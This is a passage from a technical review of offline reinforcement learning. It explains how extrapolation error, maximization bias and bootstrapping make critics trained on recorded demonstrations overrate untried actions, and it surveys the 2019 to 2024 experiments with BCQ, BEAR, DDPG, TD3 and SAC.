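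The method has only one example of each action to average, so it gives pressing the same value in both states. With a discount factor of 0.98, that value is 25.25, while returning gets 24.75. Both numbers are correct for the states in which the demonstrator took those actions. But in the second state, the learner overrides the demonstrator and presses again because pressing has the higher value, and this earns nothing. The learner fails even though the data are free of noise, the demonstrator is perfect, and the critic is exactly right about every demonstrated action.

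### How neural critics behave away from their data

Many critics, including the ones Fujimoto and colleagues trained, are ReLU networks. Their units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, so the network's output consists of flat pieces joined at creases. *Exactness at Inference (2026)* reviews earlier work on these networks and explains that the outermost pieces extend in a straight line without end.

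A robot's actions have limits, so it matters how far from the training data the predictions start to follow a straight line. Xu, Zhang and colleagues trained ReLU networks on various curved functions and examined their predictions outwards from the origin, beyond the training range (*How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, 2020). A straight line explained more than 99% of the variation in every case, and the predictions often became straight close to the training data. Their proof covers only an idealised network with two layers, infinite width and infinitesimal training steps, but the experiments gave the same result for networks of several depths and widths.

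Extrapolating in a straight line can be correct. Xu and colleagues proved that the idealised network learns a truly linear function everywhere if the training data extend in every direction from the origin. In their experiments, the error was much larger when they held one input constant in the training data or restricted some inputs to positive or negative values. Demonstrations easily have such gaps. A person who always closes the gripper to the same width leaves one of the four action numbers almost constant, so the critic has little evidence about the effects of other widths.

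Using a different kind of unit doesn't reliably solve the problem. Xu and colleagues found that networks with other units extrapolated well when the true function resembled the shape of the unit. *Exactness at Inference* reports that a network using GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, went far wrong on both sides. This was surprising because a single GELU unit rises in a straight line on one side and flattens towards zero on the other, which suggests that the network would go far wrong on only one side.

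The values of actions between demonstrated ones are usually easier to estimate. *When Data Geometry Meets Deep Function (2022)* reports that "deep Q functions interpolate well but struggle to extrapolate", and gives a theoretical bound on the critic's output that tightens as an input gets closer to the data. However, being close to the data does not guarantee an accurate estimate. If one demonstrator moves the gripper round the left of a cup and another goes round the right, the action halfway between them hits the cup.

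*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data (2025)* reports an experiment that trained critics on standard offline datasets. The training targets used only recorded next actions, so estimates for untried actions never entered the training. The experiment then searched each state for the action with the highest estimate. In a dataset from the one-legged Hopper robot, the recorded actions had an average size of 0.62, where 1 is the largest possible, while the highest-rated actions averaged 0.95. In the other three datasets reported, the recorded actions averaged 0.81 to 0.84 and the highest-rated actions 0.98 or 0.99. Adding layer normalisation, a common technique that rescales the signals inside a network, barely changed these results.

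We would expect this from a critic that extends upward trends in a straight line to the limit of the action range. The sizes of the actions show that the critic's highest estimates lay far from most of the recorded actions, where it had the least evidence. The sizes alone don't prove that the critic was wrong, because a very large action may sometimes be the best one.

### How a maximum turns the error into optimism

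These mechanisms can make a critic undervalue untried actions as well as overvalue them, because a starting value can be too low and a line can slope down as easily as up. Fujimoto and colleagues say that extrapolation error is not necessarily positive. It turns into overestimation when the learner picks the highest of many such estimates.

Even if the critic's error for each action averages zero, maximization bias grows with the spread of the errors, and with fixed data that spread can be far larger for untried actions. The learner is therefore likely to choose an untried action and severely overestimate its value. Fakoor, Mueller and colleagues (2021) call this "extrapolation-inflated overestimation" in *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning*. The overestimate then enters the training targets for other states.

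The line through two demonstrated actions shows how large this effect can be. Suppose every action between 0 and 1 is truly worth 9, and the critic's estimates at 0.1 and 0.2 have independent normal errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The line's prediction is right on average at every action, but its standard deviation grows with distance from the data. It is 2.2 at action 0 and 12 at action 1.

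If the learner can choose only between the two demonstrated actions, the higher estimate is too high by 0.56 on average, the figure Smith and Winkler give for two equal options. If it can choose any action from 0 to 1, the average overestimate is 5.6, ten times as large. The learner always picks one end of the range, because a sloping line is highest at an end. Half the time the line slopes up, so the learner picks action 1.0 and overestimates it by 9.6 on average. When the line slopes down, it picks action 0 and overestimates it by 1.7 on average.

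The errors at the two ends are also negatively correlated (−0.93), because a line that tilts up at one end tilts down at the other. This increases the bias, whereas the positive correlations in the previous section reduced it.

Fakoor and colleagues add that an overestimate does harm only if the learner's policy can find the overestimated action. An actor that searches the whole action range for the highest estimate is likely to find it.

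### When the data contain a few examples

The same thing can happen when an action is rare in the data but not missing. Bastani and colleagues study choices made once, such as which treatment to give a patient, so there are no later states and no bootstrapping. In one example, a treatment is a dose between 0 and 1. The outcome rises steadily from 0 to a peak at a dose just below 1, then drops back to 0 at exactly 1. Infinitely many records cover all doses evenly, but the model can only fit a straight line through the origin.

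If the peak is 10 and occurs at a dose of 0.99, the best-fitting line predicts 9.95 at a dose of 1. The learner picks that dose, whose true value is 0. The line's mean squared error over all the records is only 0.33, because it is badly wrong for only a small fraction of doses. A good average fit is therefore weak evidence that the estimate the learner acts on is accurate.

A more flexible model can avoid this mistake, but such models need regularisation, which discourages extreme fits when data are limited. Bastani and colleagues show that regularisation can cause the same problem. In their example, officials assign refugees to one of two cities and have sent almost everyone to city B. The outcome equals 10x in either city, where x is a personal characteristic (the 10 is chosen here for illustration). The model has one term for the effect of x in general and another for its extra effect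 in city B. Since almost everyone went to B, these terms are almost indistinguishable in the data, and regularisation splits the effect evenly between them.

The model then correctly predicts 10x for city B, but predicts only 5x for city A. For a person with x = 1, it underestimates city A by 5. For a person with x = −1, it predicts −5 for city A and −10 for city B, when the true outcome is −10 in both. These errors cancel on average across people, but a learner that follows the higher prediction sends people to city A only when the model overestimates it. The average outcome predicted for the learner's choices is therefore about 2 too high. The overrides do no harm here because the two cities are equally good. If city B were better by 1 for everyone, the model could learn that from the many records for city B, but for x = −1 it would still rate city A higher by 4, and the override would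 be wrongful.

Fresh data from the same officials would not expose the mistake, because the new records would again contain almost nobody in city A. A second model fitted to those records would split the effect in the same way and make the same prediction. In the experiments by Hu and Tang described earlier, by contrast, separate test questions revealed the true gains because the new versions could answer them directly.

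Bastani and colleagues also tested this in a simulation of refugee placement with 43 locations, where no way of assigning people could raise expected employment. The standard method of evaluating a new policy with a predictive model still estimated gains of around 60%. Published studies of real placement data had used this method and estimated gains of 22% to 75%. The simulation shows that choosing the highest predictions can produce apparent gains of that size even when no alternative is better than the original choices. It doesn't show that the published gains were false, and one of the teams behind those studies has since produced estimates that do not depend on predicted outcomes.

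## Bootstrapping: how one wrong value spreads to others

A robot makes many decisions in a row, and its critic learns the value of each action partly from its own estimate of the next action's value. One wrong estimate can therefore change the estimated values of many other actions, including those the demonstrator took. Placing a refugee in a city is a single decision, so a wrong prediction there affects only that choice.

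In the straight-line example above, the critic rates the untried action at 17, although it is worth only 2. Suppose a recorded episode passes through that state and the actor prefers the untried action there. With a discount factor of 0.98, the target for the demonstrated step just before it is r + 0.98 × 17, when it should be r + 0.98 × 2. The target is too high by 14.7, and training moves the critic's value for the demonstrated step towards it. The target for the step before that is too high by 14.4, provided the actor would take the demonstrated action in between. (If the actor prefers another action there, the target uses the critic's estimate for that action instead.) Fifty steps back, which is one second for the lifting arm, the error is still about 5.5.

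The training error gives no warning of this. The critic can match every target exactly and still be wrong all the way back.

Underestimates usually don't spread this way. In the TD3 paper, Fujimoto and colleagues explain that the policy avoids actions with low estimates. If the critic had rated the untried action at −13, the actor would have kept to the demonstrated one, and the −13 would never have entered a target.

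### A limit on the inherited error

Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, call this problem bootstrapping error. Their paper introduced BEAR, another method for learning from fixed data. It gives a bound on the error of Q-learning after k rounds of updates, which for an action with only one possible next state s′ is

ζₖ(s, a) ≤ δₖ(s, a) + γ maxₐ′ ζₖ₋₁(s′, a′)

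Here ζₖ is the total error, the distance between the critic's estimate and the value of taking action a and then acting optimally. The new error, δₖ, is the distance between that estimate and the target computed from the previous round's estimates. The last term is the discounted worst error at the next state.

The bound holds because an estimate can be wrong only if it misses its target or the target is wrong. The target contains the highest estimate at the next state, which differs from the highest true value there by no more than the largest error among that state's estimates.

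Kumar and colleagues expect δₖ to be large for untried actions, because training never directly reduces the error there. A demonstrated action may have almost no new error of its own and still inherit a large one from the next state. The bound is a worst case, because it counts the largest error at the next state even if the learner would never choose the action with that error. It also doesn't show whether the error is positive or negative. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Huang and Zhang, 2026) derives a version that keeps the sign, and the next state's error is still carried back, multiplied by γ.

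Kumar and colleagues illustrate the spread with a small grid. The task is to get from the top-left corner to the bottom-left, but the policy that collected the data heads for the bottom-right, with an occasional random move. With standard Q-learning, large errors spread from rarely visited regions into regions with plenty of data. If the targets use only the data-collecting policy's choices, less error spreads, but the learner then evaluates a policy that goes to the wrong corner.

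The grid learner keeps its values in a table, so updating one entry doesn't change the others. The errors must have spread through the targets. The grid is only one small problem, though, so it doesn't establish how far errors spread in a robotics task.

### Small errors at every step

A large mistake about one action isn't necessary, because small errors at many steps can add up to a large one. After an update, the critic rarely matches its target exactly. Let d be the amount by which the target still exceeds the estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues expand the critic's value one step at a time and obtain

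Q(s, a) = expected value of (r₀ − d₀) + γ(r₁ − d₁) + γ²(r₂ − d₂) + …

So the critic learns the expected return minus the discounted sum of these residual errors. If every estimate ends up 1 above its target, each d is −1. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total overestimate in a task without end is

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100

With the lifting arm's discount factor of 0.98, the total is 50, which fully cancels the arm's reward of −1 per step. The critic would then value a hopeless attempt at 0, as if the block were already in place.

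Errors that vary randomly in sign do much less damage. If the residuals along a fixed path are independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, their discounted sum has a standard deviation of only about 7 at a discount factor of 0.99. But a learner also chooses its path, and maximization bias makes the errors along the chosen path positive on average. Suppose each state offers two equally good actions that lead to the same next state, with independent residuals of that size. Picking the higher-rated action adds an average error of 0.56 per step, the figure Smith and Winkler give for two equal options. Bootstrapping adds these errors together, for a discounted total of about 56 over an endless task.

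### When an update raises its own target

So far, the untried action's mistaken value has stayed at 17, as it would in a table. But a network shares weights between actions, so raising the value of a demonstrated action can also raise the value of the untried action used in its target.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) uses a two-state example from the 1990s to explain this problem. In a version adapted to actions, a demonstrated action leads to a state where the actor prefers an untried action. The critic has a single weight, w, and rates the demonstrated action at w and the untried action at 2w. All rewards are zero, so both ratings should be zero.

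With a discount factor of 0.99, the demonstrated action's target is 0.99 × 2w, or 1.98w, which is 0.98w above the action's current value. With a step size of 0.1, the update adds 0.098w to the weight, so both w and the target grow by a factor of 1.098.

| Updates | Value of demonstrated action (w) | Its target (1.98w) | Remaining difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.98 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 2.17 | 1.08 |
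| 10 | 2.55 | 5.04 | 2.50 |
| 50 | 107 | 212 | 105 |

Each update moves the estimate towards the target, but the target moves further, so the difference between them grows. After 50 updates, both values are about 107 times as large as at the start. A smaller step size only slows the growth. The values grow whenever the discount factor is above 0.5.

If w starts at −1, it falls to −107 instead. An actor free to choose would then switch from the untried action to any action rated higher, so downward divergence is easier to stop. But Kumar and colleagues found that BCQ's value estimates for a simulated two-legged robot tended to diverge downwards.

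A learner that practises would take the untried action and receive no reward. If the episode ends there, the update for that action multiplies w by 0.6. One such update for every five updates of the demonstrated action would be enough to bring w back towards zero.

This kind of divergence depends on combining function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning (learning about a policy other than the one that produced the data), a combination researchers call the deadly triad. Murphy's explanation is that bootstrapping methods usually don't minimise any fixed quantity, because the target changes along with the weights.

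Values don't always diverge when all three ingredients are present. Van Hasselt and colleagues added a second adjustable weight to the two-state example, and the values first shot up and then returned to zero. They saw a similar pattern in an experiment with variants of DQN on 57 Atari games. Rewards were at most 1 in size and the discount factor was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100 in size. With ordinary Q-learning, 61% of runs produced estimates beyond this limit. Estimates often passed a million, but they typically came back below 100, and in no run did they grow without bound.

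The triad's ingredients still mattered. Value estimates left the possible range in 94% of the Q-learning runs that bootstrapped after a single step, compared with 21% of those that added up ten real rewards first. Replaying stored steps with large errors more often raised the share from 52% to 77%.

Runs with impossible values usually scored worse, though some Q-learning runs scored reasonably well with values around 1,000. Van Hasselt and colleagues take this to mean that the actions were still ranked roughly correctly. A learner that compares its action with a demonstrator's also depends on this ranking. But the learners in these runs all played the games as they trained, so they could collect corrections that fixed data can't provide.

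### Predicting divergence on fixed data

Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, studied what happens without those corrections. They call the process self-excitation and test for it by measuring how strongly an update at one input changes the critic's estimate at another. For a single recorded action x, followed by the actor's choice x*, the estimates diverge if

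γ × (effect of the update on x*) − (effect of the update on x) > 0

In the two-value example, the effects are 2 and 1, so the left side is 0.99 × 2 − 1 = 0.98. Multiplying this by the step size of 0.1 gives the growth of 9.8% per update. With many recorded steps, the comparison becomes a matrix of effects between all of them. Yue and colleagues' warning sign is the largest eigenvalue of this matrix, which gives the growth rate of the fastest-growing pattern of errors.

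Ordinary networks can easily produce a larger effect on x* than on x. In a two-layer ReLU network with two inputs, Yue and colleagues found that changing the output at (0.1, 0.2) changed it about 4.5 times as much at the distant point (4, 4). They attribute this to the network's straight-line behaviour far from the data. In their robot experiments, the actor's choices also moved to the edge of the action range when the values diverged. The critic then kept adjusting the values of demonstrated actions towards those of extreme actions, which rose further with each adjustment.

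The test worked well on standard offline datasets. When Yue and colleagues varied the discount factor, the runs with a positive eigenvalue were the ones whose estimates eventually exceeded a million. They also predicted when one run would fail. For a two-layer network trained with plain gradient descent, their theory implies that the inverse of the estimate falls in a straight line to zero. They fitted that line to steps 450 to 500, and it reached zero at step 605. At that point, the network's outputs stopped being valid numbers.

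The theory predicts slower growth with Adam, the optimiser that most practitioners use. The estimates of a three-layer network should rise with the cube of training time, so doubling the training time multiplies them by eight. The experiments matched this prediction.

To check the explanation, Yue and colleagues added layer normalisation to the critic, which weakens the link between distant inputs. The eigenvalue stayed low and the values remained stable, even though the learner could still choose untried actions.

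Whether the dataset keeps complete episodes also matters. In a complete episode, the data includes the next step, so training directly updates the value of the next recorded action. Yue and colleagues removed most of these next steps by keeping only a random 10% or 1% of the steps in standard robot datasets. With so little data, values diverged in all the offline methods they tested, including methods designed to prevent divergence.

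Yue and colleagues' theory leaves out one standard safeguard, a slowly updated copy of the critic that supplies the targets. It also assumes that the actor's choices and the links between inputs settle after some point in training. They observed this settling in their experiments but couldn't fully explain it. They don't extend the theory to learners that keep collecting data.

*AdamO* (2026) analyses the optimiser in a similar way and tests whether repeated updates shrink or enlarge the errors. In the two-value example, each update multiplies the error by a factor of 1.098. On pen-human, a dataset of human demonstrations for a simulated robot hand, the values exploded when this factor was above 1.

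### Inflated values for demonstrated actions

The overrides in earlier examples mostly came from errors in the estimated value of the learner's own action. With bootstrapping, the estimated value of the demonstrated action can also have a large error, because it is computed from the estimated values of the states that action leads to.

Suppose a state has a demonstrated action D and an alternative L that the learner knows from its own practice or from another demonstrator. The critic would value both correctly if it did not overrate an action in one of the next states by 5. With a discount factor of 0.98, it therefore overrates whichever action leads to that state by 4.9. The true values in this table already include the harm the actor does later by taking the overrated action.

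| True values of D and L | Which action leads to the overrated one | The critic's estimates of D and L | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 9 | L | 10 and 13.9 | wrongful override |
| 10 and 9 | D | 14.9 and 9 | correct deference |
| 9 and 10 | D | 13.9 and 10 | wrongful deference |
| 10 and 9 | both | 14.9 and 13.9 | correct deference |

So the same mistake can make a learner overrule its demonstrator or copy it too readily. In the second row, the inflated values lead the learner to defer, which is correct, but when it reaches the next state it may take the overrated action instead of the demonstrator's.

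In the first row, the overrated action could come up to 79 steps after the choice, about a second and a half for the lifting arm, and the inherited error would still exceed the gap of 1.

If L is untried, it has no training target, so errors can't spread to it directly. Its estimate changes only because it shares weights with the recorded actions, but that may be enough to change which action looks better. If an update raises D by 1 and a distant untried action by 4.5, as in Yue and colleagues' small network, updates that inflate D's estimate will soon push the untried action's estimate above it.

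### How the Q-filter can lock in a mistake

Fujimoto and colleagues describe a feedback loop between actor and critic. The critic overrates a poor action, the actor moves towards it, and the next policy update reinforces that action. Their learners had no demonstrations. With demonstrations, imitation should pull the actor back, but the Q-filter of Nair and colleagues can turn off imitation when the critic overrates the actor's poor action.

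For example, the straight-line critic gives the demonstrated action, 0.2, a rating of 9, and its rating rises by 1 for every 0.1 increase in the action. If the actor starts at 0.15, which the critic rates 8.5, the filter keeps the imitation term because the demonstrated action has the higher rating. Imitation and the critic then both move the actor towards 0.2.

At 0.2, the actor matches the demonstrator, so the imitation term doesn't pull it in either direction. The critic still gives higher ratings to larger actions, so the next update moves the actor slightly past 0.2. The critic now rates the actor's action above the demonstrated one, so the filter drops the imitation term. Nothing then stops the actor from moving all the way to the overrated action at 1.0. Without the filter, a penalty of 50 times the squared distance from the demonstrated action would have held the actor at 0.3.

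The actor's new choice also changes the critic's targets. The target for the previous step now contains 17 instead of 9, so the critic overestimates the value of the demonstrated action at that step. If the weights link the two actions as in the two-value example, raising that value also raises the 17, making the filter even less likely to restore the imitation term.

Practice can break this loop. Once experience lowers the overrated action's estimated value below the demonstrated action's, the filter turns the imitation term back on. A learner training on fixed data gets no such experience, so the imitation term can stay off for the rest of training.

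## What happens when standard learners are trained on recorded demonstrations

The 2019 papers that introduced BCQ and BEAR tested how much damage these errors do in practice. They trained standard algorithms on fixed data from demonstrators of known ability, then ran the resulting policies in a simulator. The learners often did far worse than their demonstrators. These results are now historical, since they come from the algorithms and default networks of the time.

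### DDPG on four datasets

Fujimoto and colleagues ran their main tests on Hopper-v1, a simulated one-legged robot. In each test, one DDPG agent, the demonstrator, produced the data. A second DDPG agent started from random weights and trained on those data without controlling the robot.

| Dataset | How the demonstrator produced it | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Final buffer | Recorded its whole training, with noise of standard deviation 0.5 added to its actions | 1 million |
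| Concurrent | Recorded its whole training, with noise of 0.1, while the learner trained alongside it | 1 million |
| Imitation | Finished training first, then acted as an expert | 1 million |
| Imperfect demonstrations | Acted as an expert, but took a random action 30% of the time and added noise of 0.3 to the rest | 100,000 |

Every 5,000 steps, they ran the learner's policy for ten episodes without noise and averaged the returns. They also compared the critic's average estimate with the discounted return the current policy earned, starting from 100 recorded steps. They repeated each test with five random seeds and published the results as curves, without tables of exact scores.

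The final buffer contained everything from an untrained agent's first attempts to a trained agent's hops. The noise of 0.5 also spread the recorded actions widely, since the largest possible action is 1. Fujimoto and colleagues hoped this variety would cover the actions a new learner might choose. The learner still did significantly worse than the demonstrator, and its value estimates were highly unstable.

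The concurrent test is more surprising because the demonstrator and the learner used the same algorithm and learned from the same recordings over the same million steps. They had different starting weights, and only the demonstrator controlled the robot. The demonstrator's value estimates stayed stable while the learner's diverged, and the learner did much worse in every trial.

The demonstrator could try the actions it overrated, and the resulting data corrected its mistakes. The learner trained on the same data but could not try actions itself, so the data corrected its mistakes only when both agents happened to overrate the same action. Fujimoto and colleagues conclude that the difference between the two agents' initial policies was enough to cause the failure.

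*The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reproduced this result on Atari games and named it the tandem effect. A passive DQN generally failed to learn adequately from the same data stream that was enough for an identical active DQN. The failure is therefore not limited to Hopper or DDPG.

### A million steps from an expert

The imitation dataset comes closest to the situation of a learner with good demonstrations. Fujimoto and colleagues trained 15 DDPG agents, kept the best five as demonstrators, and had each record a million steps. Behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to copy the recorded actions and ignores rewards, did well on this dataset and outperformed every other method in the comparison.

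DDPG failed to learn the task from the same recordings. Fujimoto and colleagues report that it quickly began taking non-expert actions whose values it had extrapolated too optimistically, and that its value estimates rapidly diverged.

The actor started from random weights, so at first it proposed actions that were rare in the data, and nothing in DDPG's update moved its actions towards the expert's.

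Another experiment on the same dataset supports this account. BCQ generates actions that resemble the recorded ones, then a second network adjusts each action by up to a fixed amount. When Fujimoto and colleagues raised that limit, returns clearly dropped and the value estimates became less stable. This is stronger evidence than the failure of DDPG alone, because the expert data stayed the same and only the limit changed. However, a higher limit affects both the actions the robot takes and the actions in the critic's targets, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

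### Demonstrations with mistakes

In the imperfect-demonstrations dataset, 30% of the recorded actions were random. Learners should often have been right to overrule the demonstrator in this dataset, because the expert's usual action would normally have been better than the random one.

DDPG still did poorly, as did a version of DQN that divides each dimension of the action into ten settings and picks the highest-rated setting for each. This version has no actor, so the failure doesn't depend on training an actor to seek high estimates. Behavioural cloning also did poorly, since it copies mistakes along with good actions. BCQ strongly outperformed the noisy demonstrator, so the recordings contained enough information to improve on the demonstrator.

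This dataset was a tenth the size of the others, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of DDPG's difficulty came from the noise rather than the shortage of data. But the comparison does show that a learner free to follow its critic does not automatically sort the good demonstrations from the bad.

### Huge predicted values, negative returns

Kumar and colleagues first trained soft actor-critic (SAC) on expert data from HalfCheetah-v2, a task in which a simulated robot runs. SAC is related to DDPG, but its policy chooses actions partly at random and receives a bonus for staying random. The task's reward is forward speed minus a small penalty for effort, so a robot that did nothing would score about zero.

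SAC's policy did worse than standing still. Its returns were negative, but the critic's Q-values, which are meant to predict returns, were positive and large even on a logarithmic scale.

When Kumar and colleagues varied the number of training samples, the gap between predicted values and real returns remained. This suggests that the cause was not ordinary overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of a small sample, since more data normally reduce overfitting. The result makes sense if the problem lies in untried actions, because a larger dataset from the same expert mostly adds more examples of actions the critic has already been trained on.

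### Expert data and random data

Kumar and colleagues then compared three kinds of demonstrator on four simulated robots. One chose every action uniformly at random, one was a partly trained SAC policy, and one was a SAC policy trained until it stopped improving. Each recorded a million steps. They used TD3 as the standard learner and averaged its returns over five seeds.

TD3 often did well on the random data and failed on the optimal data, so a standard learner could learn more from a demonstrator with no skill than from an excellent one. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to the range of actions in the random data. On the data from the partly trained policy, TD3 fell far behind BEAR.

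TD3's failure on optimal data also shows that taking the lower of two critics' estimates is not enough to prevent overestimation, because both critics are trained on the same recordings and can overrate the same untried action.

The plots, however, compare each learner with the average return in its own dataset, so "doing well" is easier on random data, where that average is low. An engineer with expert recordings would do better to copy them than to replace them with random ones. The result applies to a learner that follows its critic, and good demonstrations didn't make that learner safe.

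Fujimoto and colleagues also saw DDPG succeed on random data in two much simpler tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching a target with a two-jointed arm. It learned both with only 5,000 random steps. They explain that a random policy can cover most of such a small problem, but in harder tasks it generally never reaches the states that matter.

Adding some randomness to a demonstrator doesn't reliably make its recordings easier to learn from, even though DDPG succeeded on random data. DDPG struggled on the final buffer, which had heavy noise, and on the imperfect demonstrations, where 30% of the actions were random.

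### An offline version of DQfD

One method in the BEAR comparison, Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations (DQfD), was designed to learn from demonstrations. It adds a term to the critic's training that favours demonstrated actions over others. The original version trains on recordings first, then also learns by acting in the environment. Kumar and colleagues tested a version that trained only on fixed data, with a similar term added to a standard actor-critic algorithm.

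Raising the estimates for demonstrated actions should make overrides less likely. But an offline adaptation of DQfD that does this often diverged, and its results varied greatly from run to run, for example on HalfCheetah. It could also be unstable on random and optimal data. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to accumulated error from untried actions. Their result doesn't show that the original DQfD fails when it can practise.

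### The 2019 Atari benchmark

These robots all have continuous actions, whereas an Atari player chooses from at most 18 joystick moves. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues, 2019) tested whether standard learners also fail when there are so few actions to choose from.

The demonstrator was a DQN agent, still only partly trained after 10 million steps. It then generated 10 million new steps of recorded play in each of nine games. It took random actions on a fifth of steps in 80% of episodes, and on one step in a thousand in the rest. If all episodes were equally long, about 16% of the recorded actions would be random.

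DQN, QR-DQN and REM were the standard learners trained on these recordings. QR-DQN estimates 50 points of the distribution of possible returns and acts on their average, while REM trains on random mixtures of 200 estimates. All three performed poorly. QR-DQN was clearly the best, but it generally did worse than the demonstrator, even when the demonstrator's score included its random actions.

The learners had as many recorded steps as the demonstrator had needed to train, and they made four times as many updates. When a critic's errors compound, extra updates may do more harm than good. Fujimoto and colleagues found that drops in score coincided with diverging value estimates, and that the best-scoring methods had stable estimates.

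KL-Control, which penalises departures from an estimate of the demonstrator's policy, often started strongly and then failed as its values diverged downwards rather than upwards. It did well in the two games where its values stayed stable. Overestimation therefore can't be the only way unstable values cause a learner to fail.

The benchmark's results seemed to contradict an earlier 2019 report by Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi that standard algorithms trained on fixed Atari data could match a learner that practised. Agarwal and colleagues had used the complete training history of a DQN agent, 50 million steps from a long series of changing policies. Fujimoto and colleagues used 10 million steps from a single policy and concluded that the earlier success depended on large and varied data.

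That is plausible, but the two studies' datasets differ in both size and variety, so comparing them can't show which matters more. The SAC experiment suggests that a large dataset is not enough when all the data come from one expert. The final-buffer test suggests that a complete training history is not always enough either, at least when it covers only a million steps and the actions are continuous.

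### What the returns and value curves can show

The three 2019 papers report each learner's performance and average value estimate but don't count overrides, so they provide only indirect evidence of wrongful ones.

Returns do allow one firm conclusion. For any learner L and demonstrator D, a standard identity gives

return of L − return of D = expected sum, over the states L visits, of [Q_D(s, L's action) − Q_D(s, D's action)]

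where Q_D is the value of an action if the demonstrator takes over afterwards. (With discounted returns, the terms in the sum need the same discounting.) If the left side is negative, at least one term on the right is negative too. A learner that scores below its expert must therefore have taken an action worse than the expert's somewhere along its route.

But we can't tell from the difference in returns how many such actions there were. If the learner scored 1,000 less than the expert, it might have made one mistake that lowered its return by 1,000, or a thousand mistakes that each lowered it by 1.

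Some of these mistakes may not have been overrides. The learner may have reached a state the expert never visited, where there was no demonstrated action to overrule. Or the critic may have preferred the expert's action while the actor failed to produce it. The identity also assumes that the demonstrator takes over after each action, whereas DDPG's critic estimates the return if the actor takes over.

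Fujimoto and colleagues measured the true values in the value curves by starting from recorded states and actions. The curves therefore show that the critic's values were far too high, but they don't show how much larger the error was for the learner's own action than for the demonstrated one, which determines whether the learner overrules the demonstrator.

With a simulator, researchers could directly count how often the learner wrongly overrules the demonstrator. For each recorded state, they could note whether the critic rates the learner's action or the demonstrator's higher, then reset the simulator to that state and run episodes starting with each action. An override would be wrongful if the critic rated the learner's action higher but the demonstrator's earned more on average.

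*The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which studies the tandem effect, comes closer to such a count. After 100 million steps of training, the active and passive learners disagreed about the best action in more than 75% of states, averaged over 57 Atari games. Their estimates tended to be similar for the actions the active learner preferred and less closely related for the others. The paper presents this comparison of estimates as an informal observation, but we would expect it if errors are larger on actions that the data seldom contain.

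Still, not every disagreement is a mistake. In many Atari states, several moves lead to almost the same result, so a learner could disagree most of the time and lose little. The passive learners' poor scores indicate that some of their choices were harmful, but not what share of the 75% were.

Returns can also be low when value estimates don't explode. In another test on the expert Hopper data, Fujimoto and colleagues trained ensembles of 4 or 10 critics and had the actor choose the actions on which the critics' estimates differed least. If this disagreement were a perfect measure of uncertainty, the actor would have imitated the expert. The value estimates were stable, but the actor departed from the expert's actions and got lower returns. Overestimation can't explain its choices, because it wasn't trained to seek high values.

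### Whether the critic is the main problem

Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) later questioned whether bad value estimates are usually what limits learners trained on fixed data. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, they considered two other possibilities. A learner might have a good critic but use it badly when training its policy, or its policy might perform badly in states missing from the data.

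They combined different ways of training the critic with different ways of turning its estimates into a policy, and varied the amount of data for each. One critic, SARSA, uses the recorded next action in its targets. Another, IQL, approximates the value of the best recorded action by penalising underestimates more heavily than overestimates. The table gives the average scores for one task, in which a simulated robot runs.

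| Critic | Copy recorded actions, giving more weight to highly rated ones | Follow the critic, with a penalty for leaving the data | Pick the highest-rated of several imitated actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 71 | 101 | 77 |
| SARSA | 78 | 131 | 89 |

Switching from weighted copying to following the critic with a penalty raised the score by 30 points with an IQL critic and by 53 with a SARSA critic. Switching the critic from IQL to SARSA raised it by 7 to 30 points. The penalised method did about as well as weighted copying or better in 15 of the 16 combinations of task and critic that Park and colleagues tested. On a Hopper dataset with IQL, however, the two methods scored nearly the same, at 52 and 53.

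These results are consistent with the 2019 experiments, because the critics that Park and colleagues tested never use untried actions in their targets, and the policies stay close to the data. Together, these features prevent much of what went wrong with DDPG, TD3 and SAC. Park and colleagues warn that a mismatch between the data and the learned policy can cause catastrophic overestimation if nothing is done about it, but they studied what limits a learner once that problem is under control.

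They also found that learners often chose very well in states like those in the data, and that their main weakness was in new states they reached when they ran. This could have contributed to the failure on the imitation dataset, since a learner that departs from the expert soon reaches states the expert never saw. But a policy trained by behavioural cloning on the same recordings did well despite having no more experience of other states, so something else must first have taken DDPG off the expert's route.

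### Overfitting and loss of plasticity

Other explanations concern the neural network itself. The network can overfit its data or lose plasticity, the ability to keep learning after long training. Either could produce bad value estimates even if maximization played no special role.

In *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic* (2024), Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues compared these explanations by training 64 variants of SAC on 14 simulated tasks, with ten random seeds for each. They measured overestimation as the critic's estimate minus the average return of five test runs, and overfitting as the critic's error on fresh data divided by its error on training data. For plasticity, they tracked several signs, including the share of inactive units and the size of the critic's gradients.

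Across both families of tasks, overestimation correlated most strongly with poor returns. The exceptions were two very hard tasks in which a simulated dog has to trot or run. Overestimation was highest in those tasks, but returns were more closely related to the size of the gradients. Nauman and colleagues suggest that overestimation predicts performance well only after more basic training problems are solved.

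Their interventions make it hard to treat these as separate causes. Layer normalisation reduced overestimation more than methods designed for that purpose. Periodically resetting the network, which is meant to restore plasticity, was also particularly effective against overestimation. If one change improves several things at once, we can't tell from a higher return which improvement caused it.

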